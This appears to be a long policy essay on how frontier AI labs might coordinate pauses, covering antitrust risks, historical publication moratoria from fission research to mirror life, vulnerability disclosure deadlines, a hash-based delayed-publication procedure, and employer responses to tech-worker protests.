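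In June 2026, Anthropic said it "would expect" to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which is weaker than promising to do so. It also said that a credible pause would need labs in several countries, rules for starting and ending it, and someone to settle disputes. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines the statement. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, repeats its author's description of the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that one rival will always refuse. A staff pledge that depends on every lab taking part has the same weakness. A company could answer the criticism by naming the four or five rivals that matter most.

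The wording of a conditional promise can determine whether it binds anyone. Suppose OpenAI promises to delay its next model if Google delays, and Google promises to delay if OpenAI does. Both can keep releasing models indefinitely without breaking their word, because neither has delayed first. They could avoid this by each promising to delay from 1 March if the other has signed the same text by then, so that both are bound once the second company signs.

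Conditions in a safety commitment can also excuse a company from being careful. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This protects OpenAI from losing out to a careless competitor, but one company's lapse can then lead others to relax their safeguards.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a more detailed scheme for pausing, in which labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the other labs, which stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety standards. The trigger is a test result, which is harder to dispute than a general feeling that things are moving too fast. But a lab that expects to fail has a reason to choose an easy test, so somebody else should set it.

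### Checking that a lab has kept its word

Anyone can see whether a company has put a model on sale or published its weights, but it is much harder to check whether it has stopped training one. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training begin. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. This makes the delay more believable, though it doesn't show that Anthropic used the time well.

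Outside inspectors could see more, and could check training schedules, computing use and who is using an unreleased model. In September Amodei proposed that evaluators from organisations such as METR, which tests AI models, should work inside labs with much the same access as employees. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that he compared them to officials who supervise banks from inside. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for rivals, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says evaluators have since started work there. Inspectors would need the right to publish bad news without the company's approval, and an income that didn't depend on its goodwill.

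An agreement between rivals also needs a penalty for cheating. If a lab would earn an extra $400 million by releasing a model a month early, and the others have a 50% chance of proving that it broke the agreement, the fine has to exceed $800 million to deter it. If inspectors raise that chance to 90%, a fine of about $445 million is enough. But a contract in which competitors promise to keep products off the market, enforced by inspectors and fines, looks very much like a cartel.

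### Restraint as a restraint of trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. But they treat some kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and deals between competitors to limit output, as illegal per se, without weighing their effects. A joint promise not to release models could easily count as a limit on output.

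Felstead shows that the risk depends on how the labs organise a pause.

| How labs pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each contracts separately with the same auditor | Moderate, because one lab's failed test still halts others |
| They sign an agreement with one another | High |
| A law requires them to pause | Largely removed |

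The voluntary arrangement with the least legal risk is also the least reliable. Commitment, checks and penalties make a pause work, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove an illegal agreement.

Professionals who restricted competition to protect the public have generally lost in American courts. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

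About 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. refused new cases until the city paid them more, arguing that better pay would give their clients a better defence. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court still found the boycott illegal per se, partly because the lawyers stood to gain from it. AI labs that delayed their models would lose sales, but they would also save on training and could charge more for their existing products, so a judge might suspect their motives too.

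*Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1990) is slightly more encouraging for the labs. The American Medical Association had told doctors that it was unethical to work with chiropractors, and a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that this was an illegal boycott. But the courts were willing to consider a defence based on patient care. The association had to show that its concern was genuine and reasonable, and that it could not have protected patients in a way that restricted competition less. It failed on the last point. By the same reasoning, an agreement to delay one model over a danger found in testing would be easier to defend than an agreement on a general slowdown.

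Employees who strike against their own employer are better protected, because American antitrust law exempts genuine labour disputes. The Washington lawyers lacked that protection because they worked for themselves, and freelance data workers who boycotted a client together might lack it too. A pact between staff at two labs on which models to build is harder to classify, because it concerns the companies' products more than the staff's working conditions.

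European law poses a similar problem. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, points to the European Commission's action against German carmakers that had agreed to limit their emissions technology. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021. Both cases involve competitors agreeing to develop a technology more slowly, although the carmakers' technology reduced harm and the labs' might cause it.

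### The exemption the labs asked for

Companies can ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. It issued several quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to work together, according to ProMarket. But reviews often take months, and a letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026.

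On 23 July, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to exempt some cooperation on AI. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies agree to delay the release, training or development of AI to reduce certain security risks, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and theft or distillation by hostile countries. The companies would first have to tell the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction went. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial, which would be hard for companies that profit when a rival's product is late.

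The bill also has weaknesses. The public would not see the companies' notices to the Justice Department, so outsiders would struggle to tell a safety measure from a cartel. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the covered risks overall. An official who believed that any pause would help China could use this power against the kind of slowdown the labs have discussed.

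Just Security published the most detailed case for the bill, written by people who had helped to shape it. They compare the bill with a 2015 law that let companies share information about cyberattacks. The comparison works well for sharing warnings about a threat, but less well for delaying products, which the 2015 law did not cover.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. AI companies then asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called the request "moat-digging" and suspected that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*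 reports that the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division thought existing law was sufficient, but offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted clearer guidance. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Congress does not appear to have passed any exemption by early December 2026.

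If a law required every lab to wait, they could all do so without conspiring. At the end of November, Amodei asked for a law that would make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

### What restricted release costs

When a lab limits access to a model, fewer people can look for its faults. The formula behind the unilateralist's curse applies here. Suppose each outside team that studies a model has a 1% chance of finding a dangerous flaw. The chance that at least one team finds it is about 40% with 50 teams and over 99% with 500. Wider access also makes attackers more likely to find flaws, so it helps most when defenders can repair a flaw before someone exploits it.

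Restricted access also makes research harder to repeat. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model that wrote code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about 100 academic papers had relied on it. OpenAI restored access for researchers after complaints, but it could have refused. With open weights, scientists can keep the exact version they tested.

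The people who keep access gain power over those who don't. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos to repair their software months before other organisations, so a small hospital outside the group might have stayed exposed for longer than a large bank inside it. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an argument that this arrangement could break antitrust law, and warns that labs which help to set safety thresholds can use them to keep competitors out. The lab also keeps full access, so holding a model back may increase its lead if it uses that model to build a better one. To address this, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones, which is short compared with the months that outsiders waited for Mythos.

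Developers could reduce these drawbacks without giving everyone the weights. They could let independent researchers apply for access through a university or public body, so that the lab could not exclude its critics. They could also set a date on which a restriction ends unless an outside panel renews it. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had no such date, and two recent graduates were the first to release the full-size model publicly.

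## Publishing on agreed conditions

A researcher can delay a risky paper, much as a company can delay a risky model, but may then lose credit to someone who publishes first. Conditional publication reduces that loss. Authors agree to withhold a finding until a stated condition is met, and in return they keep their claim to have found it first.

Suppose being first with a result is worth 10 points to a researcher, and there is a 60% chance that a rival will find and publish it within a year. A researcher who waits out the year alone can expect only 4 points. If a journal has recorded when the paper arrived, and colleagues respect that date, the researcher might lose only 1 point by waiting. If the rival has agreed to wait too, the result also stays out of print. The last column shows how much harm the researcher would have to expect from publication, in the same points, for waiting to be worthwhile.

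| How the researcher waits | Credit lost | Chance the result stays unpublished | Harm that justifies waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 6 | 40% | 15 |
| With a recorded date | 1 | 40% | 2.5 |
| With a recorded date, and the rival waits too | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The recorded date makes the largest difference in this example, although physicists offered one another one in 1939 and their plan still failed.

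### Szilard's request for silence

Early in 1939, physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released further neutrons, a chain reaction might follow. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had been worrying about chain reactions since 1933. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, warning that such a reaction might make bombs possible and promising to send a cable if the New York physicists agreed to stop publishing (Spencer Weart, *Scientists with a secret*, 1976).

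Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered Szilard's idea with "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in mid-March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and had just sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded a reluctant Fermi to delay publication. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the full plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support.

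Joliot's group refused. Its members disliked secrecy in principle and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees without much standing. They also thought nuclear power was much closer than nuclear weapons, and feared they would struggle to raise money for it if others published first. An American press release had wrongly suggested that a Washington laboratory had already beaten them, so there seemed to be no secret left to keep. The US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to a letter submitted to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the plan.

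On 22 April, *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

A recorded date would have protected Joliot's scientific reputation, but it would not have protected his funding or assured him that others would stay silent. Weart thinks the French would have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or Niels Bohr had written to them about it.

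### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, tried again in 1940. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and proposed that it keep track of papers on fission. Some members were sceptical, according to *Gregory Breit*, the notes of a telephone interview by Weart (1975). Breit became chairman of a subcommittee, which was officially about isotopes because he did not want to mention uranium.

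Editors sent Breit any paper they had doubts about. He usually circulated it to the subcommittee's other five members and then told the editor whether to print it. Authors would keep their claims to priority, because Breit expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The subcommittee had no legal power to stop anyone from publishing, but within a few weeks it controlled everything that American journals printed about fission.

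The war was probably the main reason for this success. German troops were overrunning France, and the physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Scientists in Britain and France had already stopped publishing on fission, so Americans who waited were less likely to lose out to them. The promise of credit can't explain the success, since Szilard had offered much the same a year earlier.

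Breit also had the Academy's support and didn't need to persuade every laboratory. Nearly all important American physics papers went through John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, so a few editors could make the agreement work.

Credit still mattered to younger scientists. Szilard told the government's uranium committee that physicists who had not yet made their names should get some compensation for staying silent, perhaps an addition to their salaries. The committee did nothing about it.

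Breit's system almost came too late. On 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on producing neptunium, the first step towards making plutonium. They had not seen the connection with fission. A few weeks earlier, Szilard had persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper explaining where that step could lead. Authors asked to submit only the papers they think are dangerous will miss some, so Breit was wise to ask for everything on the subject.

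One decision not to publish may have been very important. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi wanted to publish, but Columbia's George Pegram asked him not to. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and gave up on it. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. The evidence supports no more than Weart's claim that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

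### What the silence cost

Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted two papers on the discovery of plutonium in early 1941. The *Physical Review* did not print them until April 1946. The researchers still received credit, and Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

Nobody had settled in advance who could end the delay. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reports that Tate sent 18 withheld papers and letters to the printer in March 1946, then asked the president of the American Physical Society whether he should stop them. The president referred him to Richard Tolman, who had chaired the bomb project's declassification committee. Tolman replied that Tate had no legal duty to consult anyone but that it would be prudent, and suggested an official at the project to ask.

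Szilard waited even longer to publish. He had submitted a paper on a uranium and carbon reactor in February 1940, before the government paid for such research. In August 1946 the Army asked him not to publish it for the time being.

The secrecy also reduced the open literature. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was not secret. Many physicists had moved to war work by then, so the subcommittee was only partly responsible.

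Suspicion also harmed some people. Breit recalled that prejudice kept Szilard off the list of people to consult, although he had campaigned for secrecy longer than anyone. Silence did not prevent the bomb. Several of the physicists who kept the secret later helped build it, so the agreement delayed other countries while their own continued its work.

### Later agreements

Scientists have made several agreements of this kind since. Some delay a publication, while others stop the experiments themselves.

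| Agreement | What it covers | Who decides when it ends | How long | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, from 1940 | Papers on uranium fission | Breit's subcommittee, later the government | Over five years for some papers | Nearly complete in the United States |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two types of gene-splicing experiment | A conference of scientists | Seven months | No known breach |
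| Cryptography, from 1981 | Papers that authors choose to submit | The author, after advice from a spy agency | No fixed term | Partial |
| H5N1 flu, 2012–13 | Experiments that help the virus spread between mammals | The researchers | 60 days planned, a year in practice | No known breach |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Work aimed at creating a mirror organism | Nobody named | Until research shows it is safe | Too early to tell |
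| Software flaws | Each flaw a researcher reports | The calendar | Usually 90 days, soon 30 for some | High, with some lapses |

In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone two types of gene-splicing experiment, including some that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Waiting was fairly easy because the halt covered only a few named experiments and researchers knew when they would meet to reconsider it.

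The National Security Agency (NSA), which judged papers under the cryptography agreement, had a strong interest in the outcome because it breaks foreign codes and benefits when other people's codes stay weak. In 1981, a study group recommended that authors send the agency their papers before publication, though they could ignore its advice. In 1989, Xerox held back a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the agency objected. A reviewer passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

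The 2012 flu pause came after two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The US government had asked *Nature* and *Science* to print only the teams' main conclusions, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). The two teams and other flu researchers then announced a 60-day halt to such experiments (University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought*, 2012). They partly modelled the halt on the DNA moratorium. Ron Fouchier, one of the researchers, acknowledged that they were worried the government might stop the research (CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*).

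The researchers extended the pause to allow time for safety reviews, which reached different conclusions in different countries. Dutch advisers accepted enhanced level 3 containment, whereas Canada's public health agency required level 4 for viruses that could spread efficiently between people. After almost eight months, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, argued that scientists with approval from their governments and institutions should resume. In January 2013 the researchers, who wanted to restart their own experiments, declared the pause over in a letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, because some countries had met the pause's aims and others were close.

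Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, scientists published a 299-page report in which they asked funders not to support such research and colleagues to pause it, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several members of the group had once hoped to create mirror organisms themselves. They thought nobody would be able to do so for at least a decade, so scientists could give up the goal without losing a result that was nearly ready to publish.

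A statement from a 2025 conference, quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. This puts the burden of proof on people who want to create it, but doesn't specify who would judge the proof. Scientists also disagree about where to stop. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some would already draw the line at mirror ribosomes, which would make mirror proteins. Funders can enforce part of the agreement in the meantime. According to ECOticias, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy refuse to fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms.

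A RAND report summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* calls secrecy about mirror life infeasible because the materials and skills are available around the world. It recommends open cooperation, especially with China.

### Software flaws and the 90-day clock

Security researchers avoid indefinite delay by setting a deadline. They report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish it after a fixed period, whether or not the maker has repaired it. The deadline gives the maker time to fix the flaw and a reason to do so promptly. It also causes arguments, as in January 2015, when Google published a Windows flaw at the end of a 90-day deadline, two days before Microsoft planned to release a fix.

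AI has made long deadlines riskier, because if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The table is based on a constant monthly chance that someone else finds the flaw.

| Monthly chance that someone else finds it | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 22% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 93% |

In the first row, keeping the flaw secret for 90 days protects users fairly well. In the second, someone else, possibly a criminal, will have found it by then about half the time.

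Google's security team Project Zero changed its disclosure policy in November 2026, as Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure*. With few exceptions, it now publishes every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the company has fixed it. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The team used to negotiate with companies about whether a flaw was fixed and whether they deserved more time, but AI now finds so many flaws that this was becoming unmanageable.

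Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a limit of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic's policy is more flexible than Google's. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maintainer who is making progress can get another 14 days, and the company may adjust a deadline when a fix is exceptionally complex.

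Maintainers are already struggling. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source software and knew of patches for only 629, or 12%, though some of the reports were just days old. The company had also missed its own deadlines. Some serious flaws were still unpublished more than 90 days after it reported them, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

Software companies told Project Zero that a very short limit might make them fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones, or stop trying to meet the deadline. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. These are good reasons to shorten deadlines gradually and to send fixes along with reports, as Anthropic tries to do, but weaker reasons to keep the old limit, because attackers will not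 wait for overworked volunteers to fix the flaws.

### What AI companies hold back

AI companies also limit what their researchers publish, often for commercial reasons. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules, citing seven current and former scientists (The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). According to extracts in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, the extracts said. Researchers also said the company had held back work that made Google's models look weak or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's (Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*).

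A company rule like this protects the company's lead. Managers decide which papers count as strategic, and authors can't appeal to an independent judge. If a rival publishes the same idea in the fourth month, the author loses the credit, while Google may still have gained four months to build a product. Conditions that researchers set for themselves would depend on the danger to the public and protect the author's claim to credit during the delay. A paper showing that a company's own model is unsafe would be a useful test, because the company has a reason to bury findings that the public has reason to want published.

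As of December 2026, researchers at AI companies do not appear to have set up anything like Breit's committee. Such an arrangement would be harder to enforce now, because scientists post papers online without waiting for an editor. Employers can still stop their own staff from publishing, so an agreement would probably need the labs' consent as well as the authors'. The closest working arrangements are for software flaws that AI discovers. For example, Anthropic's partners with early access to its Mythos model asked for confidentiality about what it found. The company later loosened the terms so they could share important findings more widely, as Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reported in May 2026.

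### A sample procedure

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a university researcher finds a cheap way to strip the safeguards from four companies' AI models. An agreement between researchers, journals and the companies could work like this:

1. The researcher finishes the paper, adds a long random number to the file and computes its digital fingerprint. Two independent services record the fingerprint and the date.
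2. The researcher names a condition, which is that all four companies have repaired the weakness.
3. Five judges read the paper. Three of them must agree that the companies have met the condition.
4. The delay expires after 90 days, on 30 May. Four judges can extend it once, to 29 July, if they publish their reasons.
5. Security staff at the four companies and two outside teams get the full paper immediately, and may use it only to test and repair models.
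6. The journal prints the paper with 1 March as its date and includes the random number, so that anyone can check the fingerprint.

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. Scientists have used cruder methods for centuries. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and gave the solution two years later. Szilard posted himself a copy of a corrected page in February 1940, and in 1946 he offered the postmark as proof of the date.

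Anthropic already uses fingerprints for software flaws, and had listed 7,349 by November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each one covers a document with the flaw's description and the steps to reproduce it. At first the public sees only the fingerprint and a date. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the document and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint.

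Anthropic never removes a fingerprint from the list, even if it withdraws the finding. This matters because a dishonest author could deposit 20 conflicting claims and later reveal only the one that proved right. But the dates on the list come from Anthropic's own records, and can be earlier than the day it computed the fingerprint. A scientist competing for priority would need somebody else to record the date.

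### Rediscovery and clues

If a second researcher who has joined the agreement finds the same weakness on 20 April, they deposit a fingerprint too. The judges, who have now read both papers, should take the coincidence as a warning that others may soon find it, and consider bringing publication forward. Both papers would appear with their own deposit dates. If someone outside the agreement publishes the weakness, the first researcher should be free to publish the same day with the earlier deposit date, though other scientists may still remember the paper they read first. Journals and conferences would have to agree beforehand to honour deposits.

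In March 2026, Google's quantum computing group announced that future quantum computers could break the cryptography behind many cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) previously thought necessary. Babbush and Neven (2026) explained in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that the group had consulted the US government and withheld the circuits, the detailed instructions for the attack. Instead, it published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify the claim without learning how to carry out the attack. The paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), also gave a fingerprint of each circuit.

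The secret lasted about two months. In *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, Schrottenloher (2026) published a design that needed around 1.5% more qubits than Google's but at least 6.5% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. Craig Gidney, who had found the original improvement at Google, was not surprised. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he says that his group had explained the key technique in an earlier paper and that Schrottenloher had made the connection.

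Gidney now thinks the group should have published everything. Announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals also learn whom to threaten. These objections apply mainly to announcing the result, which Google had to do if it wanted cryptocurrency developers to prepare. In the sample procedure, the public sees only a string of characters until the paper comes out, and the people who need to make repairs are told privately. That works for four companies, but not for a weakness that millions of people have to fix.

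If a well-known specialist in biological weapons deposits a fingerprint, rivals may guess the paper's subject from that alone. Researchers could avoid this by depositing fingerprints of all their papers, including harmless ones. The random number stops anyone from discovering the text by computing the fingerprints of likely sentences until one matches.

A fingerprint also doesn't show that a result is correct. Google's zero-knowledge proof was supposed to show this, but two weeks after it appeared, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) described bugs in the code that had let the security firm forge a better result. Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims stood. The judges in the sample procedure would read the paper itself, and should ask a specialist to repeat the main test before they delay anything.

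### Delay without end and interested judges

The author, the companies or the judges may always find a reason to wait longer. An independent body could hold the paper and publish it on the expiry date unless the judges vote for the one permitted extension. This would guard against what happened to Szilard's paper and against the kind of lapse that left some of Anthropic's reports unpublished.

Automatic publication would be reckless for some findings. Companies can fix a model they control, but nobody can update human immune systems against a new virus, and open weights stay in circulation no matter how long the author delays publication. For these findings, the agreement could require the judges to publish the general conclusion on the expiry date, withhold the method, and review that decision every year. The author would get public credit, but other scientists could not fully check the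 work. Withholding the method should require the votes of all five judges, because otherwise the exception could become routine.

Choosing judges is hard because the people who understand a finding best often have something to gain from the decision. The NSA wanted to break codes, for example, and the flu researchers wanted to restart their experiments. In the sample procedure, employees of the four companies would have a reason to hide an embarrassing weakness, while employees of a fifth company would have a reason to reveal it. The companies should therefore give evidence but not vote. Judges could come from universities and public security agencies in more than one country, declare their funding and publish their votes.

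A fixed deadline has no such bias, but it is the same for a minor flaw as for a catastrophe. Judges are most useful when the harm is severe and hard to repair. For an ordinary weakness in a chatbot, a recorded date and a 90-day limit would probably be enough. The researcher could start with two timestamps and an email to the company.

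## What employers can do in return and what the law protects

An employer's mildest response to collective action is to keep talking and concede nothing, which the CWU accuses Google of doing for nearly six months at DeepMind. A company can also make it harder to organise. Google closed many internal mailing lists after the Maven protests, and in 2019 it hired IRI Consultants, a firm known for anti-union work, in connection with an effort called Project Vivian. KTVZ reported that Google later said it had decided not to use the resulting materials or ideas.

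Managers can also move an organiser to other work, as Meredith Whittaker said Google tried to do after the 2018 walkout. This is hard to challenge in court, because companies routinely reorganise teams and the employee would have to prove the motive. Dismissal is easier to see, but few of the best-known cases have led to a ruling.

| Employer and year | People dismissed | Employer's reason | Legal result by early December 2026 |
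|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | 5 | Breaches of security rules | Settled on secret terms |
| Google, 2020 | Timnit Gebru | Says she resigned | No known case |
| Google, 2024 | 28 to about 50 | Disrupting offices | Labour board charge unresolved |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 2 | Holding a banned event on campus | Labour board's lawyers found it lawful |
| Microsoft, 2025 | At least 6 | Disruption and misconduct | No known ruling |
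| Rockstar, 2025 | 31 in Britain, 3 in Canada | Sharing confidential information | Judgment pending in Britain |

### Google's dismissals

In November 2019, Google fired four employees, including three who had organised against selling cloud services to US Customs and Border Protection. It accused them of data security violations, such as looking at and sharing colleagues' work materials and calendars, according to KQED's *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize*. In December, Google fired a fifth employee, Kathryn Spiers, for abusing her access to internal tools. She had made a pop-up that reminded colleagues of their rights when they visited IRI's website.

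A year later the National Labor Relations Board accused Google of firing Spiers and one of the four, Laurence Berland, to discourage others from organising, CBS News reported. The board's lawyers at first left out the three who had campaigned against the border contract, then added them in 2021 after a change of administration. Berland settled with Google in 2021 and the other four did so in March 2022, on terms that Dave and Love of Reuters could not establish. By then a judge had ordered the company to hand over more than 1,500 documents, according to Masmoudi (2022), in *Today's News & Commentary*. Spiers concluded that there was "no real recourse." The settlements prevented a ruling that might have established whether American law protects staff who object to a customer.

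The remedies are weak. Fortune's *Google settles employee fired over activism* (2021) explains that the board can order a company to reinstate people with back pay but can't impose punitive damages, and that appeals can take years. The board also deducts what people have earned elsewhere. If a company unlawfully dismisses an engineer on $300,000 a year who finds an equally well-paid job after three months, the company owes about $75,000 in lost salary, even if the case lasts two years. A large company might be willing to pay that much to frighten its other employees.

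Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff. She set conditions for staying and said that if they were not met she would agree a leaving date. Google told her it accepted her resignation immediately, but she says the company fired her. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting her, and Sundar Pichai apologised for the doubts her departure caused, but she did not return. As a manager, she may have counted as a supervisor, in which case American labour law would not have protected her.

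On 16 April 2024, Google staff held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people that week and later confirmed more dismissals, but it did not confirm the protesters' count of about 50 in total. According to HR NEWS, Google said that everyone it dismissed had taken a direct part in disrupting its offices. Some of the people it fired disputed this, saying that many of the others had never gone inside.

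The protesters Google dismissed filed a charge with the labour board on 29 April 2024, and two and a half years later nobody had reported an outcome. Some also sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination at work. HR Dive reported that a judge let those claims proceed but threw out some claims under state law. Discrimination law gives dismissed protesters another way to sue, but they have to show more than Google's dislike of their politics.

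Microsoft also fired protesters in 2025: an engineer who had interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary event, another who had interrupted a speech by its chief executive, and four more after protests that included occupying Brad Smith's office.

Employers have a reasonable case against occupations and interruptions. Colleagues who never agreed to the protest still have to work around it, and a company that tolerates one occupation will find it hard to refuse the next. These arguments are much weaker against people who only signed a petition or organised a meeting.

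### When a protest is about the product

In the United States, Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *Eastex, Inc. v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this could cover political campaigning, such as the union newsletter in that case, which discussed the minimum wage and a state labour law. But the court added that some causes have too little to do with people's interests as employees to be protected.

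The labour board's lawyers applied that limit to a protest at Microsoft in July 2026. In 2024, two employees had invited all staff to a walkout, vigil and fundraiser over Gaza at the company's headquarters. Security staff repeatedly asked them to use public land nearby, but they went ahead on the campus and Microsoft fired them. The lawyers' advice, the NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026), concluded that the protest was unprotected because it aimed to end Microsoft's ties with Israel, raise awareness and collect money for relief.

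The invitation linked to a toolkit, which linked to an old petition with one demand about the safety of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff. The lawyers thought this connection was too indirect. They also rejected an argument that the contracts could reduce employees' pay by damaging Microsoft's reputation and then its profits. On their reading of earlier cases, Section 7 does not cover attempts to influence a company's product or general direction, even if these also affect its finances.

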